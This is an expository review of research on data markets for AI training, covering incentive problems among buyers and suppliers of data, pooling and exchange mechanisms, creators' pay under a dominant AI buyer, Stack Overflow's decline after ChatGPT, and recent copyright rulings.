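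Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods*, show that the same problem arises whenever several buyers pay for a non-rival good with a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on results, provided that the payments give each supplier a dominant level of effort. This covers goods other than data and payments that don't use peer comparison, such as those based on questions with known answers. Starting from any equilibrium, the buyers can reach another by dividing the fixed sums differently.

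Mathematicians have ways of choosing among many equilibria, and Wadhwa and Dong tried two of them:

- A variational equilibrium must pass a test that adds up the effects of a small change on all the buyers' costs. Moving a dollar of the bill from one buyer to another changes the total by zero, so if one split passes the test, all the others with the same penalty rates pass too.
- A normalised equilibrium compares how much each buyer would save if a worker accepted one dollar less. Every buyer would save exactly one dollar, so every split in which all the buyers pay something qualifies.

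Wadhwa and Dong conclude that changing the payment contracts is unlikely to produce a unique prediction, and that the theory needs a different model or a new idea of equilibrium. Real buyers might settle on one outcome through bargaining or custom, which the model leaves out.

### Exclusive contracts

If each worker sells to only one buyer, the buyers are no longer linked. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* shows that any equilibrium is then unique and efficient, but only for a given assignment of workers to buyers. If even one worker sells to two buyers, there are again infinitely many ways to split the payments between the buyers.

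In the four-worker example, exclusive contracts are much worse than the problem they solve. Each of the two buyers needs at least two workers for peer comparison, so each gets two. Each buyer asks its workers for an effort of 0.5 each and has an estimation error of 1, for a total cost of 2. The two buyers' costs add up to 4, compared with 2.89 when they share all four workers. The workers do 15% more work in total, and each buyer's estimation error is 73% larger.

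Jones and Tonetti similarly argue in *Consumers should own their data* that exclusive rights to data hold back competition and growth across whole industries. They note that firms may hoard their data for fear that a competitor will displace them. In their model, giving consumers the rights to their own data comes close to the best outcome, because consumers gain from selling it to many buyers.

The case for exclusive contracts is stronger when the buyers compete with each other. Westenbroek and his co-authors model this competition by letting each of two buyers gain ζ, a number between 0 and 1, for every unit of the other's estimation error. Under shared contracts, a buyer's incentive to pay for accuracy falls from 1/16 to (1 − ζ)/16 per unit of variance. When ζ is 1/3, this cancels the excess incentive, and the workers' effort is 0.354, the best level if only accuracy and effort count.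 When ζ is above 2/3, effort falls below 0.25, and shared data becomes less accurate than exclusive data would be. At ζ = 1, neither buyer wants to pay for accuracy that also helps its rival.

*Exclusive Dealing* (1998) argues that, broadly, manufacturers and a retailer end up with whichever arrangement gives them the largest joint profit, exclusive or not. By that standard, the two data buyers should share the workers, since sharing lowers their combined cost for every value of ζ. A buyer is more likely to want exclusivity if it can keep its rival from getting any comparable data.

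### Buying through a broker

The buyers could also act together. If two buyers agree to split the workers' pay equally, each wants the effort that minimises its own error plus half the cost of the effort. That effort is 0.354 per worker, which is the ideal level. A broker could make the offers on their behalf, and each buyer's total cost would be 1.41. Westenbroek and colleagues suggest such a trusted intermediary as one possible remedy.

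An equal split is suitable only if the buyers value accuracy equally. Otherwise, the broker needs to know each buyer's value, and buyers have a reason to understate it. Suppose the broker divides the bill in proportion to the values buyers report. If one of two identical buyers reports half its true value, the broker buys less effort and the error rises from 0.71 to 0.82. But that buyer's share of the bill falls from 0.71 to 0.41, so its combined loss from error and payment falls from 1.41 to 1.22. Refusing to supply buyers who report no value wouldn't stop this smaller lie. The broker could give less accurate copies to buyers who report lower values, but that would destroy useful information.

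Selling at posted prices doesn't avoid these difficulties. In ordinary markets where buyers' benefits are linear, no seller can gain by changing its price if prices balance supply and demand. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) points out that this doesn't hold for goods that can be copied, such as data.

Buyers also have to trust a shared supplier not to favour a competitor. The data-labelling company Scale AI was working for several AI developers in June 2025, when Meta invested billions of dollars in it and hired its founder. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was cutting ties with the company days later. According to Verdict, which cited Reuters, developers feared that sharing proprietary data with Scale could reveal their strategies to a rival. A broker meant to help competitors share data will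 probably face the same suspicion.

### When rivals' data causes harm

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) describes how firms can lose from a competitor's data. Clients are more likely to visit a firm that predicts accurately, and more likely to accept its offer once there. More training data therefore helps a firm, but it also takes clients from its competitors.

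Suppose two firms each have an accuracy of 80%, and a new dataset would raise it to 90%. A client chooses between them with odds given by the fourth power of their accuracies, then accepts an offer with a probability equal to the chosen firm's accuracy. Expected profits per client, before paying for the data, are:

| Who has the data | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
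| First firm only | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If both firms got the data free, each would gain 0.05. But a seller can charge each 0.14, because a firm that refuses falls behind if the other buys. At that price, buying is a dominant strategy for both, and each ends up with 0.31, less than if the dataset had never existed. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) finds the same effect in a more general model. A seller of information earns more when its buyers compete harder, because it can threaten to supply their rivals exclusively.

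*Selling Data to a Competitor* (2023) shows that a firm can sometimes sell its data to a rival and leave both better off. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* presents a contract that divides the gains equally, gives no firm a reason to cheat, and can't be replaced by one that is better for everyone.

#### Charging buyers for the harm they cause

*Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) studies a platform on which sellers post fixed prices and buyers choose the datasets they want. One buyer's purchases can harm the others. Without intervention, each buyer picks the datasets with the highest value minus price, because it can't affect the harm that others do to it.

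This can eliminate all the benefits of the market. Suppose each of 11 buyers can gain 1 from one dataset or 0.9 from another. Buying the first reduces the gain of each of the other ten buyers by 0.1, while buying the second harms nobody. Everyone chooses the first, and each buyer gains 1 but loses 1 from the others' purchases, which leaves a net gain of zero. If they had all chosen the second, each would have gained 0.9.

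Hossain and Chen propose a transaction fee equal to

α · (harm the buyer causes − harm the buyer suffers),

where the platform estimates both amounts and chooses α between 0 and 1. Buyers who do more harm than they suffer pay the fee, and the others receive money. The payments add up to zero, so the fee doesn't take anything out of the market. In the example, any α above 0.1 makes everyone choose the harmless dataset. Since nobody then causes any harm, no money changes hands.

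With n buyers, the total loss compared with the best possible outcome is at most n(1 − α) plus a term for the platform's errors. If the estimates are perfect and α is 1, the loss is zero. The platform needs to know how the harm differs from one purchase to another for every pair of buyers, but not what the data is worth to each buyer. It can overestimate all harms by the same amount without affecting anyone's choice. For competing firms, the platform has to estimate how much business each would lose if another got a particular dataset, and the firms have a reason to exaggerate. A buyer facing a large fee might also avoid it by dealing with the seller directly.

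The fee deals with which datasets firms buy when the quality of those datasets is already fixed. To correct the excess effort in the four-worker example, a platform could instead cap two buyers' penalty rates at 1/16. Both would then choose exactly 1/16, and the workers would put in the ideal effort of 0.354. To set the cap, the platform would need to know how much the buyers value accuracy, and the buyers would still have to settle who pays.

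## Suppliers rewarded only by a better shared model

Hospitals are often not allowed to sell patient records, and academic norms discourage researchers from selling data, as Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) point out in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*. But they can pool their data and share the resulting model. Every member of such a group is both a supplier and a buyer, and the only reward for careful work is a more accurate model. The model's accuracy is then a public good, because it benefits every member, including those who did nothing to improve it.

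### Why a larger group learns no more

Suppose n laboratories estimate the same number, each with the noise curve 1/e, so that a laboratory's precision equals its effort. They weight the reports by precision, and the error of the shared estimate is 1/P, where P is the total precision. Each laboratory minimises

1/P + its own effort.

One more unit of effort reduces the error by about 1/P² and costs 1, so no laboratory wants to add more once P reaches 1, however many laboratories join.

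The members' combined error and effort is n/P + P, which is lowest at P = √n. With 100 members, the error variance is therefore 1 instead of the optimal 0.1, and the combined error and effort is 101 instead of 20. A laboratory is still better off joining, because its error plus effort would be 2 if it worked alone, compared with an average of about 1.01 in the group. This improvement comes entirely from doing less work, since the data are no better.

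### The linear-regression game

*Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) extends this to groups that fit a linear model. Each member has public characteristics, such as age, and a private value, such as a test result, and chooses how precisely to reveal that value. Greater precision may take more work, or it may reduce members' privacy, in which case they protect themselves by adding noise. The analyst sees each member's precision, for instance because a hospital database adds the noise, and uses generalised least squares to give more precise reports more weight.

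In equilibrium, the members behave as if they were jointly minimising the sum of everyone's costs plus the estimation error, with the error counted only once. The ideal plan counts it n times, since n members suffer from it. If each member's marginal cost rises with precision, there is only one equilibrium in which the analyst can estimate the model. (There can also be useless ones. A line needs two points, so if nobody else contributes, a single member can't help by starting.)

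How much the group loses depends on how quickly cost rises with precision. Suppose a precision of λ costs λᵖ, where p is at least 1. If the members care about the variance of the estimate, the total cost for a group of n members is at most n^(1/(p+1)) times the minimum. For 100 members, this limit is 10 when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 2. The total cost for the laboratories above, where p is 1, is 5.05 times the minimum.

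#### Whether least squares is still the best method

When the precisions are fixed, generalised least squares has the lowest variance of all linear unbiased methods. *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) concluded that it stays the best when members choose their precision. The 2020 paper corrects this. The result holds if all members' costs have the same exponent p, even if the same precision costs some members more, but it can fail if the exponents differ.

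A small example shows why. One member has an instrument that gives a fixed precision of 1 for free. A second can produce any precision at a cost of 1 per unit. Under least squares, the second member contributes nothing because the total precision is already 1, so the variance is 1. Now suppose the group commits to taking the plain average of the two reports. An imprecise second report would make the average imprecise, so the second member produces a precision of 0.5. The variance falls to (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, even though least squares would be more accurate for the same two reports.

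The group has a reason to break this commitment. Once both reports are in, it could reduce the variance to 0.67 by going back to precision weights, and a second member who expected this would again do nothing. Even if the group keeps the commitment, that member's total cost is 1.25 instead of 1, so the member would rather leave. In their numerical examples, Gast and colleagues found that changing the method improved accuracy only very slightly, and they prove that the differences between members' costs limit the possible improvement.

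### How slowly the error falls

With data of fixed precision, doubling the number of suppliers halves the variance. Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources*, show that this no longer holds when suppliers choose their precision and care only about the shared model. Each new member makes the others work less. If a precision of λ costs every member λᵖ, the variance falls in proportion to

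n^(−(p−1)/(p+1)).

With the error of a single member set to 1, this gives:

| Cost of precision λ | Error with 100 members | Growth in membership needed to halve the error | Error with 100 members under the ideal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | impossible | 0.10 |
| λ^1.5 | 0.40 | 32 times | 0.063 |
| λ² | 0.22 | 8 times | 0.046 |
| λ³ | 0.10 | 4 times | 0.032 |

If precision stayed fixed, 100 members would have an error of 0.01. Free-riding explains only part of the difference, because even under the ideal plan each member puts in less effort as the group grows.

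The first row is unfortunately a very natural case, because a supplier who averages repeated measurements has a cost proportional to precision. The other rows look better because the first bit of precision costs almost nothing, so even members of a huge group contribute something. If the cost is λ + λ², the first bit is no longer almost free, and total precision never rises above 1.

When the exponents differ between members, Roussillon and colleagues can only give upper and lower limits on the error. The limits also apply to ordinary least squares, which doesn't require the analyst to know anyone's precision. But ordinary least squares, like a plain average, can't give a bad report less weight, so one member with very high costs can spoil the estimate.

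### Exchanging data one for one

In all these games, members get the whole model whatever they contribute. Hakim and colleagues propose making access depend on contribution. Each pair of members exchanges equal amounts of data, as much as the one with less can offer. If the members collect x₁, …, xₙ, then member i ends up with

xᵢ + the sum of min(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all other members j.

Suppose all 100 laboratories collect the same amount. A laboratory that collects one unit less now loses 100 units of data, its own and one from each of the others. Cutting back therefore raises its error by 100/P² per unit of effort saved, which isn't worthwhile if the total, P, is at most 10. Collecting more than the others brings in no extra data from them, so it isn't worthwhile either if P is at least 1. Any common level with a total between 1 and 10 is therefore an equilibrium. The lowest is as bad as the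 open pool, and the highest is the ideal plan. Every laboratory prefers the highest, so a coordinator could recommend it.

When members differ, finding the highest equilibrium takes a few more steps:

1. If everyone collects at least as much as a given member, each unit that member collects brings in n units. The coordinator works out at what total each member would stop under these terms, and fixes the member with the lowest total there.
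2. It repeats this for the remaining members with n − 1 units instead of n, then n − 2, and so on. Nobody's total may be lower than that of the member fixed before.
3. From these totals, it calculates how much each member has to collect.

Take four members, two with the noise curve 1/e and two with 4/e. The weaker two would stop at a total precision of 1, so they collect 0.25 each. The stronger two then stop at 1.41 and collect about 0.46 each. The total of everyone's error and effort compares as follows, with the last column for a group that is half strong and half weak:

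| | 4 members, all 1/e | 4 members, mixed | 100 members, all 1/e | 100 members, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 8 | 12 | 200 | 300 |
| Open pool | 5 | 5 | 101 | 101 |
| One-for-one exchange | 4 | 6.3 | 20 | 31.6 |
| Lowest possible | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Hakim and colleagues prove that, under the exchange rule, no other collection levels would make one member better off without harming another. The proof doesn't compare the exchange with other rules, and in the mixed group of four the open pool does better overall. In the pool, the weaker members collect no data, while the exchange makes each of them spend 1 on data that a stronger member could produce for 0.25. The exchange also leaves them with a precision of 1 when the group holds 1.41. In large groups, free-riding causes much larger losses, so the exchange does much better than the pool.

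The coordinator needs to know the members' costs and benefits, and members may lie about them. Honest reports are an equilibrium if the coordinator can exclude anyone who delivers less than the agreed amount and gives no credit for delivering more. If the coordinator can only recommend amounts, a member can gain by lying. Suppose one firm needs 10 data points, another needs 8, and each point costs 1 to collect. If both are honest, they collect 6 and 4. If the first firm pretends to need nothing, the second collects all 8 of its own. The first then brings 5 points and gets 5 in exchange, which saves it 1 compared with reporting honestly.

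The rule also assumes that data points are interchangeable, that members' samples don't overlap, and that the data are genuine. Some pairs of members, such as competitors or a university and a company, may be unable to exchange data. A modified procedure still finds an equilibrium that can't be improved for one member without harming another, but there may no longer be an equilibrium that everyone prefers.

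### Varying the accuracy of the model

In federated learning, members train a common model together, usually without sharing their raw data. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) shows that if every member gets the full model, only the one with the lowest costs collects data, and it collects no more than it would alone. In the paper's example, a law makes developers of self-driving cars share their driving data, and they respond by collecting less. If the task is too expensive for any developer to take on alone, nobody collects anything.

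Their remedy is to give members models of different accuracy, which a server can do by training on part of the data or by adding noise. A member who contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model as good as its own data would produce. Beyond that point, each extra data point improves the member's model by slightly more than the point costs to collect, until the model is as good as the whole pool allows. In equilibrium, every member contributes enough to get the best model, so the server never has to degrade one.

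This rule aims to collect as much data as possible from members who are free to leave, rather than to keep their combined error and effort low. Each of the 100 laboratories would contribute almost 2 units instead of the ideal 0.1. The error would fall to 0.005, but each laboratory's error and effort would still add up to 2, exactly as if it worked alone. The members would be better off in the open pool. Karimireddy and colleagues defend the aim because it benefits people who use the model, such as passengers in safer cars. In the laboratory example, though, collecting this much data would be worthwhile only if outsiders valued accuracy about 400 times as much as all the members together.

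A coordinator who knows the costs can use a milder form of the same threat, such as giving the full model to any laboratory that contributes 0.1 and nothing to the rest. Contributing 0.1 is then an equilibrium, since a laboratory's total cost is 0.2 inside the group and 2 outside it. Karimireddy and colleagues show that a coordinator who doesn't know the costs can still get members to reveal them, but has to leave the members some surplus.

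Later work on joint training has kept the idea of withholding quality, and Hakim and colleagues describe payments and deliberately corrupted data as its usual tools. One example is the sharing scheme of Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, which adds noise when a laboratory's data disagree with the others'. Unlike the 2022 mechanism, it does not assume that contributions are genuine.

### When access is enough and when money is needed

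Access to the model can replace payment only if the group can withhold the model from those who don't contribute. A hospital consortium, for example, can keep a diagnostic tool from outsiders. But if a medical study finds a treatment that any doctor can prescribe, people benefit whether or not they took part, as in the regression game.

If members can pay each other, the group doesn't need outside money. Suppose the 100 laboratories take a plain average and use the peer-comparison payment with a fixed sum of 0.1 and a penalty rate of 0.0099. The penalty and each laboratory's own interest in the estimate together make an effort of 0.1 a dominant strategy. The expected penalty equals the fixed sum, so the average payment is zero. The laboratories accept this because they want the estimate. They still need a reserve, as a buyer on a fixed budget does.

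Users have to pay the best suppliers in money when those suppliers have no use for the model. Someone who rates chatbot answers for a living gains very little from a slightly better chatbot, whatever the access rule. Suppose ten hospitals with the noise curve 4/e want an estimate, and outside workers with the curve 1/e don't care about it. The hospitals can bring their total error and effort down to 12.6 by exchanging their own data one for one. If they pay the outside workers instead, the total falls to 6.3, at a price of about 0.32 per hospital.

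Roussillon and colleagues note that an analyst could in theory use payments to make the error fall at any chosen rate, but would need detailed knowledge of the suppliers' costs and possibly an unlimited budget. When cost is proportional to precision, making the error fall as 1/n requires buying the same effort from every new supplier, so total payments grow in proportion to n. The hospitals would stop adding precision long before that, once more of it is worth less to them than it costs.

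## One dominant buyer and creators whose work overlaps

Outside commissioned projects, AI companies train mainly on text, pictures and code that millions of people made for other audiences. Few companies buy such material, and much of it overlaps. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case in which one AI firm sets every price. They find that even strong copyright would give creators too little reason to work carefully, and that original work would suffer most.

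### The model

The firm wants to know X, the best answer to a user's question. Creator i supplies a piece of work

s_i = X + ε_i + β_i·η.

The term ε_i is creator i's own error, which effort reduces. The term η is an error that creators share, such as a common prejudice or a fashionable convention, and β_i measures how strongly it affects creator i. A creator with β_i = 0 is completely original. Originality in this sense always makes work more accurate, so the model does not represent novelty pursued for its own sake.

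Let h be the precision of a creator's own error. With the units chosen suitably, reaching h takes effort worth h²/2, so each further bit of precision costs more than the last. (Dai and colleagues call h itself "effort". Half the effort in their sense is half the precision, at a quarter of the cost.)

The firm offers each creator a price p per unit of h. The creator maximises ph − h²/2, and so chooses h = p. The firm then combines all the work as accurately as possible and earns revenue equal to K, the precision of its estimate. The ideal plan maximises K minus the total cost of effort. If the law lets the firm take everything for free, p is zero and nobody makes any effort.

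### Why the firm buys too little

The firm pays a creator who chooses h a total of h², which is twice the effort's cost of h²/2. It can get a little more precision only by raising the price of every unit, including those the creator would have supplied anyway, so it buys as if effort were twice as expensive as it is.

An original creator adds exactly h to K. The ideal plan maximises h − h²/2, which gives h = 1, while the firm maximises h − h², which gives h = 1/2.

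For creators who share an error, the firm's restraint has a smaller effect. Suppose N creators all have β = 1 and the shared error has variance 1. The average of their work has error variance 1 + 1/(Nh), since averaging reduces only their own errors. A little more precision from one of them raises K at the rate

1/(1 + Nh)².

The ideal plan sets h equal to this rate, while the firm sets 2h equal to it. When N is very large, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, so h³ is about 1/N² under the ideal plan and about half that under the firm's prices. Precision under the firm's prices is therefore the cube root of one half, or about 0.79, times the ideal level.

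### Why original work loses most

When the firm buys less from similar creators, their work becomes less redundant, so additional work from them is worth more. This partly offsets the firm's restraint. An original creator's work is never redundant, so it has no such offset. Dai and colleagues call the result an originality penalty.

With one original creator and 100 similar ones, the figures are:

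| | Original creator | Each similar creator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision under the ideal plan | 1 | 0.040 |
| Precision under the firm's prices | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Share of the ideal | 50% | 76% |
| Total pay | 0.25 | 0.0009 |

The original creator is still paid far more than the others. The penalty is the gap between this outcome and the ideal, and it matters because original creators would contribute so much in the ideal case. The firm's total precision is 1.25 instead of the ideal 1.80, and the original creator accounts for 0.50 of the 0.55 shortfall.

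In their introduction, Dai and colleagues also attribute creators' low effort to the overlap in their work, but in their conclusion they say that overlap only determines who bears the shortfall. The conclusion fits the model better, because redundant work earns little mainly because more of it adds little value, and the ideal plan would also include little of it.

The ranking has an exception when a creator's work is almost pure shared error. The firm then uses that work only to measure the error and subtract it from everyone else's. In an example with two creators whose β is 1 and 2.2, the more conventional one falls to 49% of the ideal and the other only to 69%. With 1.7 instead of 2.2, the more conventional creator works harder than under the ideal plan to make up for the other's reduced effort.

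### When creators rely on the model

In the second part of the argument, the market runs over time and creators use the firm's model in their own work. Dai and colleagues assume that the variance of the creators' shared error grows in proportion to the model's precision. Data also go out of date, so the firm has to keep buying.

Suppose the variance of the shared error is 1 + K, and the firm has unlimited work from creators who rely on AI. Their own errors average out completely, which leaves

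1/K = 1 + K,

so K is 0.62. If creators didn't rely on the model, K would be 1. No amount of extra data of this kind gets past the limit, but original data does. One unit of it raises K to 1.41.

Dai and colleagues assume here that the firm can't tell original work from similar work when it buys, so it pays everyone the same price. If similar work has become almost worthless and there are nine similar creators for each original one, only a tenth of what the firm buys is useful. It then loses money at any price above 0.10, although original work is worth much more. A higher price wouldn't help, because it would attract similar creators faster than original ones. If the original creators can earn more elsewhere, they leave, their old work goes out of date, and K falls from 1.41 towards 0.62.

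Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. It differs from model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety and accuracy, because here the firm buys only new data written by people. Adding more human data is a natural remedy for model collapse, but it fails here if the people who supply the data all rely on the same model.

Dai and colleagues prove that the price has a cap and that precision has a limit once original creators leave, but whether those creators leave depends on what they can earn elsewhere. The firm in this model considers only immediate profit, and a more patient firm might pay extra to keep them. If the firm could recognise original work, as it can in the first part of the paper, it could pay more for that work and the creators would have no reason to leave.

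The assumption about the shared error is also doubtful. If creators simply copy a model whose error has variance 1/K, the error they share shrinks as the model improves. Their work would then give the next model no new information, which would slow progress but not reverse it.

### An intermediary that bargains for creators

Creators whose work overlaps are weak when they bargain alone. In the market with 100 similar creators, the firm loses only 0.0016 of precision if one of them withholds ideal work. If all 100 withhold it, the firm loses 0.8, five times the sum of the individual losses.

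Dai and colleagues therefore propose an intermediary that represents all the creators, as the American organisations ASCAP and BMI do when they license music for songwriters. It pays each creator a rate per unit of precision plus a fixed sum. The rate equals the value of the last unit of precision under the ideal plan, so every creator chooses the ideal precision. The fixed sums divide the gains without affecting anyone's effort. The firm pays a matching rate and a fixed licence fee.

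A rate alone wouldn't be enough, because an original creator paid 1 per unit would receive the entire value of the work and the firm would have no reason to take part.

To set the fixed sums, the intermediary imagines everyone's precision rising together from zero to the ideal level, and credits each creator with what they add along the way. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as the firm, running it costs nothing, and nobody has another source of income. In the example, profits are then:

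| | Firm sets the prices | With the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Original creator | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Each similar creator | 0.0005 | 0.0036 |
| AI firm | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Total | 1.08 | 1.22 |

The original creator's profit doubles, but each similar creator's rises almost eightfold. Although the scheme restores the incentive for original work, its fixed sums favour conventional work. The original creator gets a rate of 1 and pays a fixed charge of 0.25, while each similar creator gets a rate of 0.04 and a small fixed bonus. The bonus is possible because the similar creators' work is worth much more in total than it would be if every unit were worth as little as the last.

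The firm does worse under collective bargaining, so it would rather keep buying from creators one by one. If it can do so, a voluntary agreement has to start from what everyone already earns, and the two sides would share only the additional 0.14. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the law should make participation compulsory. They note that collective bargaining would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law.

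The intermediary has to know each creator's costs, alternative income and dependence on the shared error, as well as the size of that error and the precision of the finished work. Dai and colleagues assume it knows all this and describe their scheme as a benchmark. Prices that readers pay for books or articles could guide the intermediary at first, but such prices will disappear for material that people make mainly to train AI.

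### How much depends on the assumptions

#### Quality in the contract

The earlier problem of hidden effort does not arise here because the firm can pay for precision directly. Dai and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to code tests, rubric scores and checked credentials. Without such measures, the firm would have to compare creators with each other, and an original creator would lose money for not sharing the others' errors.

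But if the firm can verify precision, it doesn't have to pay by the unit. It could offer the original creator slightly more than 0.5 for work of precision 1, and nothing for anything less precise. This payment covers the cost of the work, so the creator accepts, and the firm's profit rises from 0.25 to almost 0.5. The creator does the ideal amount of work even though the firm has all the bargaining power.

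Dai and colleagues consider a similar scheme, in which the firm itself combines a rate with a fixed charge. They reject it because creators would have to pay before earning anything and trust the firm to pay them later. An all-or-nothing price avoids the advance payment, but it still leaves creators with almost none of the gains and requires the firm to know their costs. Even so, it means the shortfall comes from buyer power combined with a price per unit, not from buyer power alone. The model probably describes bulk licences better than individually commissioned work.

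The one-half result also depends on how fast costs rise. If cost grew with the cube of precision, an original creator would reach 58% of the ideal. In the four-worker example, every unit of precision costs the same, so a buyer who pays by the unit covers exactly the cost of the effort and has no reason to buy less than the ideal amount.

#### One buyer

If a creator could sell to only one firm, competing firms would bid the price for original work up to 1, and its precision would be ideal for a single user. But several firms can use the same data. With two identical firms that don't compete for customers, each offers a price of only 1/3 because it benefits from what the other pays. Precision rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the ideal rises to 2 because both firms benefit, so the creator reaches only a third of it. Competition between buyers therefore increases creators' pay, but precision remains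 below the ideal.

#### Revenue in proportion to precision

Reducing error variance from 1 to 0.5 raises precision, the inverse of variance, by 1. Reducing the variance from 0.1 to about 0.09 does the same, so both improvements have equal value in the model. Dai and colleagues argue that better information has this kind of value when it guides decisions, and that AI models may gain new abilities once their errors become rare enough.

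A buyer who cares about error variance, as in the basic model of hidden effort, would value the second improvement much less. If the firm loses 3.24 per unit of error variance, which leaves the ideal plan in the example unchanged, the original creator reaches 72% of the ideal and the similar creators reach 88%. The original creator's loss is then much smaller than one half, but still larger than that of the similar creators. It remains larger as long as extra precision is worth less to a firm that already has a lot of it.

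### Why overlap can also lead to too much data

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, people share too much data because their data overlap.

Two housemates have identical habits. If an online platform learned those habits, each housemate would lose 5 in privacy and the platform would gain 6. The platform pays one housemate slightly more than 5 and learns about both. The other loses 5 and receives nothing, so the sale creates a gain of 6 and a harm of 10. Once the first has sold, the second has no privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing.

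Overlap lowers the price of data in both models, but sellers give up different things to supply it. A housemate gives up privacy, except when someone else has already revealed the same facts. The data already exist, so a low price doesn't reduce the amount available, and each sale harms somebody who isn't part of it. A creator has to put in effort, and the amount needed doesn't depend on how many others write about the same subject. Low pay therefore leads to less careful work, but selling that work doesn't directly harm other creators.

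The remedies differ accordingly. Acemoglu and colleagues find that closing a data market can make people better off and that competition between platforms may make things worse. They propose an intermediary to limit the harm from sharing data, whereas Dai and colleagues propose one to increase production.

Real creative work may involve both problems. When an illustrator sells pictures to train an image generator, other illustrators with a similar style may lose commissions to it. Dai and colleagues' model leaves out this harm, so we can't use it to determine whether the illustrator sells too little or too much.

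### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, is the best-studied case of AI displacing the human work it learned from. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow's weekly posts with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two of these sites, one Russian and one Chinese, served programmers in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to all five sites, such as holidays.

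After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5% to 24%. By the end of April 2023, the gap had grown to about 25%. Some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too, so the true effect was probably larger.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. They then dropped to 40,000 in six months. Burtch, Lee and Chen's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* also found fewer visits and questions on Stack Overflow, but no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. According to TMS Outsource's *Stack Overflow Is Dead*, which cites the site's public data, monthly questions fell 96%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 3,862 in December 2025. Without comparison sites, we can't tell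 how much of that drop AI caused.

These results support the general worry that AI can reduce the supply of its own training data. They don't test Dai and colleagues' explanation, since no AI firm was paying contributors before or after. Contributors also did a lot of unpaid work, which can't happen in their model. People answer questions partly for recognition, and they get less of it when readers go elsewhere. Among experienced and expert users, answers fell more than questions did.

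There is also little sign that the most distinctive contributions declined most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received. Posts fell by about 22% among people who had posted 1 to 100 times before, but by 15% among those who had posted more often and by 8% among newcomers. The decline was also larger for widely used programming languages than for rare ones. This suggests that people stopped posting where ChatGPT could already answer well, which would make the remaining posts less redundant. But votes and experience are crude measures of originality, and the study ended before most programmers had adopted AI.

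### Whether the law makes AI firms pay

Copyright law determines whether the price of existing work can be zero. In the United States, the main question is whether training a model on that work counts as fair use, which requires no permission or payment. American courts had not settled this as of November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

Two district court decisions from June 2025 partly favoured AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that its use of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books, but said better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on their particular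 facts.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against an AI developer, ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters editors' short summaries of court decisions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was not fair use because ROSS meant to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the material for a very similar purpose. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as harmful to fair use. The court said the case did not concern generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

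Some authors will be paid while the question remains open. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case won approval in July 2026. Such a payment compensates authors for books they have already written, so it can encourage careful work only if they expect similar payments for future books. Even then, a payment that is the same for every book does not reward making a book better.

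Fair use law matters less for work that doesn't exist yet. Dai and colleagues point out that a firm that may take published material for free can still offer a contract in advance for new material. If it needs problems, programs or ratings that nobody has published, it has to pay someone to produce them, whatever the courts decide.

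## How AI developers pay for and check human-made data

AI developers buy much of this unpublished work through intermediaries, which recruit and pay the suppliers and manage their projects. One intermediary, Mercor, was founded in 2023. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published in July 2026, reported that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

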